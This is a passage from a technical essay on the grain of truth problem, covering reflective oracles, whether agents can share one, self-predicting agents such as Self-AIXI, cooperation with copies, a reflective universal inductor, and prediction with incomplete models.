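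Different oracles cause problems only in certain games, however. Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem implies that any reflective oracle gives each player its part in some equilibrium. If a one-round game has only one equilibrium, two players with different oracles will therefore still play it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defect, and in Matching Pennies, both show heads half the time. Different oracles also cause no problems in any two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Even if such a game has several equilibria, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

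The players need to agree on an oracle when a game has several equilibria and they risk a bad outcome by playing strategies from different ones, as in coordination and bargaining. Infinitely repeated games often have many such equilibria, even when a single round has only one, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Does every theory need such an assumption?

In their conclusion, Wyeth and colleagues find it at least remotely plausible that a grain of truth is a reasonable assumption about people, since some reflective oracles are limit-computable. People should also expect others to have roughly as much computing power as they do, and because that power is limited, their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption that all players use the same oracle "critical" and say that it is hard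 to see how one could justify it, though they suggest some special groups of agents for which sharing might be reasonable. Their claim that equilibria arise naturally in repeated games also depends on its being natural to give the players a common oracle.

This concession leaves the theorems intact, but it limits what they explain about agents who have no such device in common.

A defender of the theory can reply that every account of equilibrium needs some source of coordination. *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (Colman, 2003) notes that maximising expected utility is undefined in a game without assumptions about how the others will behave. Game theory therefore adds assumptions about what the players commonly know. Textbooks often assume the equilibrium itself, and many economists assume a common prior. On this view, the shared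 oracle is another such assumption, with the advantages of being explicit and leaving players free to form their own beliefs about particular opponents.

The assumption that agents share an oracle is indeed explicit. The economist Faruk Gul objected to the common prior assumption because the states in the models are artificial, so we do not know what we would be accepting if we accepted it. A reflective oracle, by contrast, has an exact definition, and we can change the assumption that agents share one and calculate what happens, as in the game with two oracles.

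The reply does not work for a single round between players that know each other's programs. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a kind of query by which each player can choose an action, and they prove that the players' strategies then form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective for those queries. For that game, assuming that the players share a reflective oracle therefore amounts to assuming that they play an equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory that treats other players as an ordinary part of an agent's environment, like rocks or clouds, and the theorem is still useful for that purpose.

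Bayesian players in a repeated game are a better case for the defender, because sharing an oracle does not put them in equilibrium from the start. Suppose Alice and Bob share an oracle and play the A/B game without knowing each other's programs. Alice's weights lead her to expect Bob to play A with probability 0.5, so she plays A. Bob's lead him to expect Alice to play A with probability 0.2, so he plays B, and they both get 0. If they later converge to an equilibrium, they do so by learning from each other's play. The shared oracle only gives them suitable hypotheses and breaks their ties.

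The same example weakens the claim that the theory both coordinates players and leaves their beliefs open. The oracle guarantees a first-round equilibrium only if the players know each other's programs, in which case the oracle also fixes their beliefs about each other. Players with open beliefs can fail to coordinate at first even with a shared oracle.

A more ambitious version of the reply would compare the shared oracle to a social convention, such as driving on the right. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) describes the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which people's expectations about each other's expectations depend on a shared witness and on their inductive standards. If two drivers both see that everyone keeps right, the traffic they see is the witness. To expect each other to keep right tomorrow, they also need to draw similar conclusions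 from it, and to expect each other to do so.

Players cannot extend their experience with a reflective oracle to new cases in this way. Suppose there are ten pairs of programs for the A/B game, and each program queries the oracle only about the other program in its pair. The programs in different pairs may differ only in a comment that has no effect when they run. Since no pair depends on another, a reflective oracle can assign any of the three equilibria to each pair, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. Players who have seen the oracle assign A to nine pairs have no guarantee that it will assign A to the tenth. To expect A again, they need a further reason to think that the oracle treats similar programs alike, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not provide one.

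The players could avoid this problem by agreeing on a procedure that determines a single oracle. One example is the search that Leike and colleagues used to prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, if the players also agree on how to number the queries and in what order to try the partial oracles. A finite text can then specify every reply, which makes the agreement much easier to imagine. The players would still have to reach it before they play, and where their interests conflict, that may be as hard as the game itself. In the game with ten dollars, each player would want a procedure whose oracle gives that player nine.

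## The case that some agents can be expected to share an oracle

An agent that predicts only itself and its surroundings can use the same oracle for both predictions, because it doesn't have to agree on one with anyone else. Wyeth and colleagues call this sensible, although they see no general justification for sharing an oracle between players. They also speculate that members of a common culture, or subagents within one mind, might share an oracle.

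### One agent that predicts itself

AIXI plans by considering everything it could do later and assuming that it will do whatever is best. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead. It has one mixture over environments and another over strategies it might be following, and it updates the second by watching its own actions. For each action available now, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

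Practical systems do something similar to avoid long searches. MuZero, a family of game-playing programs, learns to predict the moves that its own short search selects and uses these predictions to guide later searches.

Suppose a path leads past two junctions to a prize worth 1. A wrong turn at either junction earns nothing, and staying off the path is worth 0.3. At first the agent expects to turn correctly half the time at each junction, so entering the path is worth 0.25 and it stays off. If it sometimes starts at the last junction, where it always turns correctly, it learns to expect that it will turn correctly there. Entering is then worth 0.5, so it enters. One-step choices can add up to long-range planning because each improvement in the agent's behaviour raises the value of the steps that lead to it.

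This works in general only if the agent's predictions of its own behaviour become accurate. Catt and colleagues therefore assumed that Self-AIXI's strategy belongs to the class of strategies in its mixture, but they did not construct a class that contains it. The grain of truth problem arises again here, with the agent predicting itself instead of an opponent, because its strategy is defined by a mixture that must already include that strategy.

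Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to provide a class of strategies. The agent predicts its own actions with a universal predictor for this reflective class, estimates the value of each available action, and chooses one using the tie-breaking query described earlier. Its strategy is therefore also a program with access to the oracle.

The first proof covers agents that predict their environment without an oracle. A more general theorem takes the environments from the reflective class too, and uses one oracle for both environments and strategies. The real environment only has to be in that class, which includes every computable environment, so it doesn't have to contain an oracle.

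### When self-prediction goes wrong

Including Self-AIXI's strategy in the class does not guarantee that Self-AIXI will act well. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent that wants to get from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, so its best plan is to jump in and swim, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent expects to swim with probability only 0.4, jumping is worth 0.4 to it, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, since it assumes that it will carry out its plan.

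Catt and colleagues' convergence proof adds a condition that excludes such cases. The agent's shortfall is the difference between the best value available and the value the agent expects from its own predicted behaviour. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the last, the condition requires the average shortfall after any action, from some time on, to be at most about 11 percent larger than after the action the agent takes. On the island, the shortfall is 0.6 after jumping and, if staying is final, zero after staying, so the condition fails.

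Wyeth and colleagues leave this condition open and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any pair of classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Solomonoff mixtures violate it. The paper avoids the condition by letting agents plan further and further ahead as time passes, but this brings back much of the planning that self-prediction was supposed to replace.

### One prediction for actions and observations

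Self-AIXI treats its strategy and its environment as unrelated, so its own actions give it no new evidence about the world. Wyeth proposes an agent that uses a single mixture of hypotheses about the entire history of actions and observations. Each hypothesis is a program with access to a reflective oracle, and it predicts both what the agent will do and what it will see.

For each available action, the agent adds the action to its history, updates its beliefs as if it had taken it, and computes its expected future reward. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. This is a form of evidential decision theory, under which an agent should take the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. The agent chooses only its next action, and predicts its later actions along with everything else.

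Wyeth and Hutter show why a joint prediction can fail without an oracle. They study joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the combined history but plans as AIXI does. In one example, the environment repeats the agent's last action as its next observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the mixture assigns to this rule's prediction keeps falling back, however long the history. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce one. But its own choices lie outside its hypothesis class, so the usual guarantees don't rule this out. With a reflective oracle, Wyeth's agent is in its own hypothesis class and the usual convergence theorems apply.

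The proposal addresses some problems of embedded agency. One is that the world, which includes the agent, may interfere with the agent's decisions. In Wyeth's example, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back to these rooms because it always plans to behave properly next time.

Wyeth's agent can learn to expect its own misbehaviour. Suppose a visit to a room is worth 1 if the robot behaves and 0 if it misbehaves, and staying outside is worth 0.6. If the robot expects to misbehave half the time, a visit is worth 0.5 on average, so it stays outside. Wyeth argues that the agent's choices become nearly optimal in the limit if a program with the oracle can generate the interference, and if the interference always leaves every action some fixed chance of happening. The result depends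 heavily on the second condition, because it makes the agent try every action.

The agent doesn't correct for interference, though. If something always swaps two of its actions, it still selects the one whose results it wants and gets the results of the other. It also has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how to allocate limited computation.

Wyeth also hoped to prove that such an agent acts nearly optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep using its own method of choosing. A note in the post marks this theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate actions that it doesn't take. In the islands example, suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure that it follows its actual strategy, which is never to jump. Jumping would refute that hypothesis, so the other 0.1 percent of its beliefs would determine what it expects to do in the water. If it would drown under those hypotheses,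 the agent stays on the island and so keeps following its strategy.

None of these difficulties comes from disagreement about the oracle. They would remain if everybody accepted that one agent may use one oracle.

### Subagents and cultures

The easiest case with several agents is subagents of one mind. The designer of a system whose parts must predict each other can give them all the same oracle, or the same approximation to one. The parts also have little reason to disagree about which oracle to use. In the earlier game with ten dollars, for example, the split doesn't matter if both players give their winnings to the same owner.

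A designer with this much control could often just tell each part what the others will do. A shared oracle is more useful in situations the designer didn't foresee.

A common culture gives much less reason to expect a shared oracle. Its members have separate goals, and nobody installed the same device in all of them. They share a finite number of conventions, and the earlier example with ten pairs of programs showed that agreement on nine cases doesn't determine a reflective oracle's answer on the tenth.

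*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons to expect agents to resemble each other without anybody arranging it. They may share a creation process, like AI systems built from one base model or organisms with common genes. They may also have separately reached similar solutions to similar problems. The paper calls this resemblance functional similarity and argues that an agent should use it in prediction.

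Its agents, like Wyeth's, have a single mixture over worlds that include themselves. The paper builds suitable hypothesis classes with a reflective oracle and, alternatively, with a reflective universal inductor. It measures functional similarity by comparing the probability of a combination of strategy and environment with what that probability would be if the two were independent. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be running strategy F or strategy G, and thinks the same about another agent. If the agents' strategies were independent, the probability that both run F would be 0.25. If the agent instead gives this a probability of 0.4, the similarity is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits.

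If both run F, the bound on the agent's total prediction loss improves by the same amount, from 2 bits to about 1.32. If one runs F and the other G, the bound worsens to about 3.32 bits. Averaged over the agent's own prior, predictions that allow for similarity are never worse than predictions that ignore it.

### Cooperating with a copy

The main application is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. But if copies always choose alike, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

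The paper also considers players who don't know whether they are copies. They play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Let p be the probability that the opponent is a copy, and c the probability that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. Conditional on each action, the expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 2p + 2(1 − p)c
- defect: 1 + 2(1 − p)c

Cooperating is better exactly when p is above one half.

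Each round in which both players do the same thing is evidence that they are copies. Suppose each starts with p = 0.2, and that a strategy drawn at random from the prior would defect throughout the first one, two or three rounds against a defector with probability 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2. These made-up numbers give:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Choice in the next round |
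|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.56 | cooperate |

Both players cooperate from the fourth round on. This result depends on the prior. If one in ten random strategies defected forever, players who started with p = 0.05 could never raise p above about 0.34, so they would always defect.

The paper argues that simplicity favours a high starting value, because a world with two copies of an agent takes about half as many bits to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity. This overstates the case, because although a world with copies is far more probable than a world with any particular unrelated opponent, there are a great many unrelated opponents. If it takes three extra bits to specify that the second agent runs the first agent's program, the copy has a weight of 1/8, while the weights of all the other programs may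 add up to almost 1. Simplicity alone then guarantees a starting probability of only about 0.11, though this does not shrink as the agents become more complicated.

The argument also depends on evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, and a player's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice in the same round. Defecting raises the player's payoff by one whatever the copy does. Sharing an oracle is therefore not enough for this kind of cooperation. The earlier players share one, but they reason causally and would defect even against an exact copy.

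A shared oracle is not necessary either. The two players in the example need no oracle, since they have the same prior and a fixed rule for ties. Their strategies are also simple enough to be in the class from the start.

### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action assumes that the others' strategies stay the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines an embedded equilibrium, which drops this assumption. The players agree on a probability distribution over possible worlds, which describes how their strategies may depend on each other. Each player uses this distribution to work out what the others would be doing if it took an action it never actually takes.

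For the twins, the distribution might give probability 0.999 to both cooperating and 0.001 to both defecting. A player who conditions on defecting then expects the other to defect too, so neither gains by defecting. This still holds as the 0.001 shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If the distribution made the strategies independent, defecting would again be better.

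The players have common knowledge of the distribution, so the equilibrium also relies on prior agreement. The paper's convergence theorem for repeated games goes further and requires all players to have the same mixture. This is a kind of common prior, and it restricts their beliefs more than a shared oracle does.

Players with different mixtures still converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their mixtures have a grain of truth and give every history positive probability. Each player then responds optimally to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs, but the players may disagree about what would follow from actions that nobody takes. In games with unknown rewards, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. One player may cooperate because it expects a copy of itself to do the same, and another because it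 wrongly believes that cooperating causes its opponent to cooperate.

Wyeth points out that, with a reflective oracle, an agent's joint mixture and Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the other's probability. Both therefore learn to predict what actually happens. Similarity can still matter to decisions, because the fraction may be tiny. Two agents can agree almost perfectly about the actions they take and still disagree about the alternatives, and the twins' reason to cooperate depends on those alternatives.

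### From similarity to a shared oracle

Two agents can run the same program and still consult different oracles. They may then fail to coordinate, like the two players with different oracles in the earlier A/B game.

Physical copies are a better case, since no real machine contains a reflective oracle, and whatever the original uses instead is copied too. Two copies in the same state with the same inputs will therefore give the same answers, though their answers may later differ. For example, if they approximate an oracle by Leike and colleagues' search, a copy that searches for longer may discard a partial oracle that the other still uses.

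There is much less reason to expect a shared oracle among agents that merely learned similar solutions. Learning tends to remove differences that affect success, but reflective oracles can differ on questions with several equally consistent answers. Suppose we train two groups of agents separately on a game that pays 1 whenever both players choose the same side of the road. One group may settle on the left and the other on the right. Agents in each group play perfectly with each other, but a pair with one agent from each group will crash, even if all the agents have the same design.

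The same problem affects tests for a shared oracle. Reflective oracles hardly differ on ordinary programs that always halt, so matching answers to a million questions about such programs would show only that both agents are competent. A useful test needs questions on which reflective oracles can differ.

A shared creation process may well lead agents to agree on many of those questions too, but they share an oracle only if they agree on all of them. If two agents have a 0.99 probability of agreeing on each question, independently of the others, the chance that they agree on all of a thousand questions is about 1 in 23,000.

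A defender can reply that in a single game between known programs, the agents' oracles only have to agree on the queries those programs can make, directly or through other programs. Subagents built for one task could meet this requirement, and so could copies that stay synchronised. This reply doesn't help Bayesian players whose hypotheses are the whole reflective class. If their oracles differ, each player's hypotheses may still not include the other's strategy, even if the players had the same training and have always acted alike.

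## Fixing a prior instead of an oracle

Agents might find it easier to agree on a prior than on the answers to every question about every program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines an oracle that answers questions only about the forecasts of one Bayesian predictor, the reflective universal inductor, whose prior weights are chosen in advance. This predictor can predict worlds containing agents that consult it.

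### The predictor and its oracle

Each hypothesis is a program that describes a whole world. The program takes no input and prints a sequence of bits that encodes everything an agent does and sees. The program can toss coins and query an oracle, τ, which returns 1 or 0.

The only rule is that before printing each bit, a program must compute, without making any queries, a limit on how many it will make, and then keep to that limit. It can choose a different limit for each bit and do any amount of ordinary computation. Ordinary programs make no queries, so the class includes all of them.

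Let w be a prior that gives every program M a positive weight w_M. The weights add up to at most one, and a program must be able to approximate them from below, as it can with simplicity weights. The predictor is the mixture

ρ(h) = w₁λ₁(h) + w₂λ₂(h) + w₃λ₃(h) + …

where λ_M(h) is the probability that program M prints a history beginning with h when τ answers its queries. The forecast that bit b comes next after h is ρ(b|h) = ρ(hb)/ρ(h).

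A query to τ consists of a bit b, a history h and a rational threshold p, and means "Is ρ(b|h) greater than p?" The oracle fits the prior w if it meets these conditions for every query:

- It always replies 1 if ρ(b|h) is above p.
- It always replies 0 if ρ(b|h) is below p.
- It may reply at random if they are equal.

The definition is circular, since ρ depends on τ's replies and those replies must be correct about ρ. A small example shows how both conditions can hold. Suppose a contrary program with weight 0.2 queries τ on whether ρ's probability that the first bit is 1 is above one half, then prints the opposite of the reply. Programs that ignore this reply contribute 0.45 to the probability of 1 and 0.25 to the probability of 0. The remaining 0.1 of the weight is on programs that never print anything.

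If τ always replied 1, the contrary program would print 0, and ρ would give 1 a probability of only 0.45. If τ always replied 0, that probability would be 0.65. Either constant reply would be wrong, so τ has to reply 1 with probability 0.75. The contrary program then prints 1 a quarter of the time, and ρ gives 1 a probability of 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

The forecast for 0 is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.4, so the two forecasts add up to 0.9. τ leaves the missing 0.1 unassigned, whereas a reflective oracle would divide it between the outputs of the silent programs. The paper suggests reading this missing 0.1 as the probability that the world, including the agent, ceases to exist.

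### Why such an oracle exists

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that every prior of this kind has at least one suitable τ. The proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the proof for reflective oracles. A candidate now consists of a reply probability for every query and a guess at each of ρ's forecasts. The guesses determine the permitted replies as before. The revised guesses are the forecasts the mixture would make if its programs received the candidate's replies.

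The hard part is showing that these forecasts change continuously with the replies. In the earlier proof, each guess covered only one step ahead, so it depended on at most one reply. But a forecast of ρ depends on complete runs of programs, which can be arbitrarily long.

Without the limit on queries, continuity would fail. Consider a program that makes a series of different queries and prints 1 as soon as it receives the reply 1. Suppose each of the first 100 queries gets that reply with probability 1/100, and later queries never do. The program prints 1 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.634. With 1,000 queries and a probability of 1/1,000 each, the result is about 0.632, and it stays close to that as the number of queries grows, even though each query's probability of getting the reply 1 approaches zero. In the limit, every reply is 0 and the program never prints anything, so its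 probability of printing 1 drops from about 0.632 to zero.

A reflective oracle can handle this jump. The program in the limit never answers, so the oracle can assign it any cutoff, including 0.632. An oracle that leaves missing probability unassigned cannot do this, so the new construction restricts its programs.

If a program can make at most ten queries before its next bit, any particular run is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable with τ as with an oracle that answers every query by tossing a fair coin. With the coin, the runs beyond some length that still print a bit have a total probability below one in a billion. With any other oracle, their total probability is therefore below about one in a million. The remaining runs involve finitely many queries, so small changes in the probabilities of the replies cause only small changes in the forecast. The program may choose its query limit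 at random, but it does so before its first query, so the oracle cannot influence the choice.

### An agent inside the world it predicts

An agent can find any forecast of ρ by binary search, as with a reflective oracle. The paper's method needs at most 180 queries to find the probability of a ten-bit string to within 0.01. This maximum depends only on the string's length and the precision, so the agent can compute it in advance and obey the rule.

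The agent uses the forecasts to estimate the value of each action, looking a fixed number of steps ahead, so its decision procedure is a permitted program. We can combine several agents' programs and a program for their game into one program that runs them in turn and passes each one's output to the others. This combined program describes a world in which every agent consults ρ, and it is one of the hypotheses in ρ. If its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, ρ loses at most 500 bits in predicting that world. No program has to run ρ, because the agents only name histories in their queries.

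With a reflective oracle, an agent can compare two actions exactly by querying the oracle about a program built for the purpose. But agents cannot query τ about individual programs, and finding an exact value can require infinitely many queries. They therefore use estimates and choose actions that are nearly best for a finite plan.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lets the plans grow longer and the errors shrink over time. It proves that such agents approach a form of the subjective embedded equilibrium described in the previous section. This is enough for learning, but it only approximately meets the second condition of the original grain of truth problem, because that condition requires an exact best response inside the class.

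### Comparison with a reflective oracle

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for a reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| A query names | a program, a history and a threshold | a bit, a history and a threshold |
| The reply concerns | the output of that program | the forecast of one mixture over all programs |
| Probability lost to programs that never answer | the oracle assigns it to outputs | it stays unassigned |
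| Queries a program can make | any number | a number fixed before the first query |
| Planning | exact, with no final step | approximate, over finitely many steps |
| Prior weights | each agent can choose its own | the oracle depends on one set of weights |
| Computability | some are limit-computable | none is estimable, and the existence proof gives no upper bound |

With a reflective oracle, turning the weighted sum over hypotheses into forecasts required the self-referring program Q. The new oracle makes this much simpler, because τ gives direct access to the forecasts.

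The treatment of missing probability also brings ρ closer to Solomonoff induction. With a reflective oracle, programs that never answer still affect the forecasts, in a way unrelated to their complexity. The paper calls this a minor drawback for prediction, because if the true environment always answers, the bound on total loss holds however the oracle completes the other programs. The gain is therefore mostly conceptual, while losing exact planning and the freedom to choose prior weights changes what agents can do.

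Less is known about how hard τ is to compute, but it cannot be estimable. If it were, a program could use the trick from the first section against ρ, estimating ρ's forecasts without an oracle and then outputting the less likely bit, even though that program is one of ρ's hypotheses.

Neither the account of the inductor nor the existence proof in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that any such oracle is limit-computable. The search that Leike and colleagues used for reflective oracles does not carry over directly. It rejects a partial oracle when the outputs found so far contradict the oracle's replies. Suppose a partial oracle replies that a forecast of ρ is above 0.7 when it is really 0.6. To reject that reply, the search would have to establish that programs still running will never supply the missing 0.1. Longer runs can reveal new outputs, but they cannot in general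 rule out later ones.

Wyeth, who had no part in the work, describes the approach as halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or refutes them. He does not explain the comparison. One resemblance is that a logical inductor also chooses forecasts that are consistent with how its hypotheses react to them, though unlike ρ, it is computable.

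### What the agents must share

Agents might need to agree only on the prior w, not on an oracle. This would be much simpler, because a short text can specify simplicity weights. It would work if each prior had exactly one oracle, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states that it is not clear whether each prior does.

Some priors certainly allow more than one oracle. Let C be a program that queries τ on whether ρ's probability that the first bit is 1 exceeds one half, then prints the reply (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose w gives C a weight of 0.9. If τ always replies 1, C prints 1, so ρ gives 1 a probability of at least 0.9 and the reply is correct. If τ always replies 0, C prints 0, so ρ gives 1 a probability of at most 0.1 and that reply is also correct.

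Each reply is also part of some complete oracle. The fixed-point argument still works when restricted to candidates that give the chosen reply and whose forecast for the first bit agrees with it, because every permitted revision of such a candidate also has both properties. Simplicity weights can have the same effect. In a programming language that describes C in one bit, C outweighs all the other programs combined. Whether simplicity weights have this effect in more ordinary languages is an open question.

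Two agents with the same w but different oracles could therefore start with opposite forecasts, like the two players with different reflective oracles in the A/B game. In general, the agents have to agree on τ as well as w. The paper's discussion calls the use of one oracle by all agents a crucial assumption, both here and for reflective oracles, and says that it gives the agents a "precomputed consistency".

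Sharing τ restricts beliefs more than sharing a reflective oracle does. τ's replies determine all of ρ's forecasts, so agents that predict with ρ make the same forecasts whenever they have the same history. They therefore cannot give Bob's strategy different weights, as Alice and Carol did earlier. They are like players with a common prior, so the objection that rational people openly disagree applies again.

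The agents can still differ a little in how they encode events as bits. Suppose one agent encodes rock as 0, paper as 10 and scissors as 11. A hypothesis that outputs fair coin tosses then predicts rock with probability one half, and paper and scissors with probability one quarter each. For an agent that encodes paper as 0, the same hypothesis predicts paper with probability one half. Forecasts therefore depend on the encoding, but the paper's results hold for any suitable one.

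According to the paper, all Bayesian agents that use τ have the same prior, which it lists as a drawback of the approach. In limited cases, though, agents with different weights can include each other among their hypotheses. Suppose Alice predicts with ρ, while Bob gives half his weight to ρ and half to the hypothesis that all bits are fair coin tosses. After ten bits to which ρ gave a probability of 1/64, Bob considers ρ 16 times as credible as the coin-toss hypothesis, which gave them 1/1,024. If ρ now gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1, Bob's probability is (16 × 0.9 + 0.5)/17, or about 0.88.

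Bob can compute this from Alice's oracle, and he knows in advance how many queries he needs, so Alice's hypotheses include his strategy. Bob's hypotheses also include her strategy, because he gives positive weight to every program that she does. But this works only because Bob's forecasts are easy to compute from Alice's. With arbitrary weights, Bob would need the forecasts of another mixture, and τ does not answer queries about that mixture. He could instead use an oracle built from his own weights, but the existence theorem does not show that Alice's class contains a program that uses that oracle.

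The inductor has the advantage of resembling something people can build. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares it to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict each other. Such a network returns a forecast without simulating any agent, so it avoids an endless loop. Agents that run copies of one trained network would also share its forecasts without negotiating over them. However, according to the paper, practical approximations of this kind will probably lack a grain of truth.

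### A predictor whose forecasts contain the oracle

The inductor builds an oracle around a predictor, whereas Kusum starts from a reflective oracle O and asks whether a predictor's forecasts can replace it. As reported earlier, any hypothesis that a program can compute from the forecasts of the universal predictor Q̄ belongs to the reflective class. The new question is whether a program can compute every hypothesis in that class from the forecasts.

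Dominance does not guarantee this. Any predictor that gives every history positive probability can be modified after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. After the nth of these, the new predictor doubles or halves the original odds that the next bit is 1, depending on the nth bit of a sequence that no program can compute from the original forecasts. A sequence of observations can begin with at most one of these histories, so the new predictor's probability for any history stays within a factor of two of the old one. The two predictors therefore dominate exactly the same hypotheses. But comparing the two sets of forecasts reveals the hidden sequence, so no program can compute the new forecasts from the old ones.

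Kusum uses the same histories to store useful information. First, number all the pairs that consist of a program and a history. Suppose the nth pair is program T and history x, and O completes T so that it outputs 1 after x with probability p. The new predictor copies Q̄ everywhere except after the special histories. After the nth of these, its forecast for 1 is

1/3 + p/3.

For example, if p is 0.6, the forecast is about 0.533. Anyone who knows the numbering can recover p by multiplying the forecast by three and subtracting one. If the forecast is off by at most 1/3,000, the recovered p is off by at most 1/1,000.

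The changes barely affect the predictor's performance. At most one altered forecast occurs along any sequence of observations, and it gives each bit a probability of at least one third. The new predictor therefore assigns any history at least a third of the probability that Q̄ does, so its total log loss exceeds Q̄'s by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. It still dominates the whole reflective class, and it also belongs to that class because a program with access to O can compute its forecasts.

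For this predictor, the reflective class is exactly the set of hypotheses that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Every hypothesis in the class is a completed program, and the special histories record the completed probabilities of every program after every history, so a program can compute it from the forecasts. By the earlier result, no hypothesis outside the class is computable from the forecasts.

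A program with access to the forecasts can reproduce O's replies. For any query to O, there is a program that makes only that query and outputs the reply. This program always halts, so the predictor's recorded probability that it outputs 1 is the probability that O replies 1. A program with the forecasts can look up this number and toss coins to reply with the right probability. Agents that agree on this predictor's forecasts, and on the numbering, can therefore do everything that agents with O can do, including breaking ties exactly.

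They can also still choose their own prior weights, unlike agents that share a reflective universal inductor, because they can use the forecasts as a reference table for constructing hypotheses without adopting them as beliefs. A hypothesis is also about as simple in one setting as in the other. Kusum proves that its shortest description in terms of the forecasts is as long as its shortest program with O, up to a constant that does not depend on the hypothesis.

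The theorem covers only predictors built to have this property. Kusum leaves open whether Q̄ also has it, and whether any dominant predictor in the reflective class lacks it. The example with the hidden sequence does not answer the second question, because the altered predictor may not be in the class.

Agreeing on a prediction table requires just as much here as agreeing on an oracle, though it may sound more natural. The agents also cannot reach this agreement by comparing their observations. However long they observe the same sequence, it passes through at most one of the special histories, so they can test at most one of the infinitely many entries against what they observe.

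## Predicting agents that lie outside the hypothesis class

A shared oracle or a shared forecast is a way to get Bob's strategy into Alice's hypothesis class. Another approach is to accept that his strategy may be outside it. Alice then cannot expect to learn everything about Bob's play, but she may still learn any regularities it has.

### Rules that leave part of the world open

Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. The odd bits can be anything, including an uncomputable sequence or the answers from somebody else's oracle. A person would soon predict the even bits correctly but would make no prediction about the odd ones.

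The rule is an incomplete model, which constrains some features of the data and leaves the rest open. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines such a model as a convex set of probability distributions over sequences. For this rule, the set contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to repeat. The agent does not assign probabilities to the members of the set, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

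An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, so it can be right about the rule and still badly wrong about the sequence as a whole. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, point out that the same problem arises in classification, where a program predicts the label of each image in a sequence. A simple rule may connect the labels to the images even if no simple rule produces the images.

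Lattimore and colleagues asked whether Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits of a sequence when each one repeats the bit before it, a question that had been open for six years. The answer depends on whether the predictor's forecasts are normalized, which rarely matters elsewhere. Solomonoff's predictor is a semimeasure, so it reserves some probability for the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that obeys the rule but on which this reserved probability repeatedly returns to a substantial level, so the forecast for the correct even bit never settles at 1. Rescaling the forecasts for 0 and 1 to add up to one after each history lets the predictor learn the even bits, along with every other computable rule whose predictions, when it makes them, are always correct. They left open whether the rescaled predictor also learns rules that involve chance, such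 as one under which each even bit repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9.

Kosoy instead designs a forecaster for this problem. Given any countable list of incomplete models, its forecasts almost surely converge to every true model on the list. Several models can be true at once, and the forecasts converge even if the source of the data reacts to them, as an opponent might.

The forecasts are prices in an imaginary betting market. One gambler might bet that each even bit will be a repetition. If the market prices a repetition at 0.8, the gambler pays 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bit repeats, for a profit of 0.2. A fixed-point theorem like the one behind reflective oracles shows that there are prices at which all the gamblers together cannot make a net profit. At these prices, no single gambler's profit can grow without limit. The price of a repetition must therefore approach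 1, because otherwise this gambler's profit would keep growing.

### What a reflective predictor learns

Kusum proves that the universal predictor Q̄ learns computable rules of this kind without a specially designed market. The proof compares Q̄ with an amended copy. For the even-bit rule, the copy forecasts the odd bits as Q̄ does and predicts a repetition with certainty for the even bits. A program can compute the copy's forecasts from Q̄'s, so the copy belongs to the reflective class, even if the true source of the bits does not.

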